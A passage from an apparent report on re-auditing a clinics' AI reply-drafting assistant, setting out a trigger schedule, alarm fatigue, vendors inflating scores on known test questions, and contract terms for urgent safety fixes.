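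The clinics' contract with the firm could then set out a schedule like this.

| Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| Every month | The practice manager runs 60 test questions through the clinics' own record system |
| New weights or a new base model | The auditor repeats all the behavioural tests before the clinics use the new version |
| A new prompt, filter or leaflet | The firm tests the affected subjects and a sample of the others |
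| A change in the record system, the patients or the nurses' routine | A pharmacist grades recent replies to the patients most likely to be affected |
| Four reports of serious errors in a month | A pharmacist reads the reported messages within two working days |
| Six reports of serious errors in a month | Nurses answer messages on the affected subject without drafts until someone finds the cause |
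| Twelve months since the last full audit | An outside reviewer conducts a new one, even if nothing seems to have changed |

Some parts of a full audit can be repeated less often than others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* rates findings about a model's behaviour as going out of date quickly, findings about surrounding controls such as logging and access more slowly, and findings about governance most slowly. Those ratings are for the largest AI companies, but the order seems plausible for a small firm too. The outside reviewer could grade replies every year and examine the firm's complaints procedure every second year, or sooner if management changes.

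This schedule hasn't been tested in a trial, and the savings come from invented figures. After a year or two, a deployer should replace those figures with its own, using the change log and audits to count the harmful changes and the dates to work out how long each one lasted.

### How can the schedule fail?

Staff may stop responding to alarms if too many are false. If the clinics monitor ten separate figures, each with one false alarm every seven months, they will get at least one false alarm in about four months out of five. A practice manager who has investigated six false alarms in a row will probably put off the seventh. The clinics can avoid some of these problems by monitoring only two or three figures and deciding beforehand who must do what when each alarm goes off. They should also record how many alarms lead to a real fault. If none does in a year, the threshold is probably too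 low or the figure isn't worth monitoring.

Frequent testing also makes it easier for the firm to prepare for the test. The firm runs the assistant on its own server and can read every question the clinics send, so a test question is secret only until its first use. Even without intending to cheat, the firm's engineers may fix the failures they see, which improves the score more than it improves ordinary replies.

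A reviewer can measure this effect by having pharmacists write a large pool of questions, then randomly selecting 30 new ones each month to use alongside 30 the firm has already seen. Suppose after three months the assistant has answered 88 of the 90 old questions correctly but only 75 of the 90 new ones. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, and because the selection was random, the new questions weren't harder by design. The clinics should then trust only the score on new questions. Writing 360 new questions a year at ten minutes each takes 60 hours. At €60 an hour, that costs €3,600, or €360 for each of ten groups sharing the cost.

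If a major change leads to an expensive audit, a developer has a financial reason to call it minor. It can also split one large change into several small ones, or describe its planned changes so broadly that almost nothing counts as unforeseen. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how widely to define the initial assessment. The clinics' contract should therefore list triggers by type, such as "any change to the weights", so that the firm doesn't have to judge whether its own change is important. The outside reviewer can compare the digital fingerprints of the installed files with the change log. If a file has changed without an entry, the clinics can't rely on the log.

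Strict triggers can also discourage repairs. Schnurr warns that providers may stop improving their systems if every update could mean more compliance work. If every change required a full audit first, the firm might take months to add a missing warfarin warning. The contract can prevent this by letting the firm install an urgent safety fix at once if it tells the clinics the same day, keeps the old version available and completes the usual tests within a week. Until the results arrive, nurses would write replies on the affected subject themselves.
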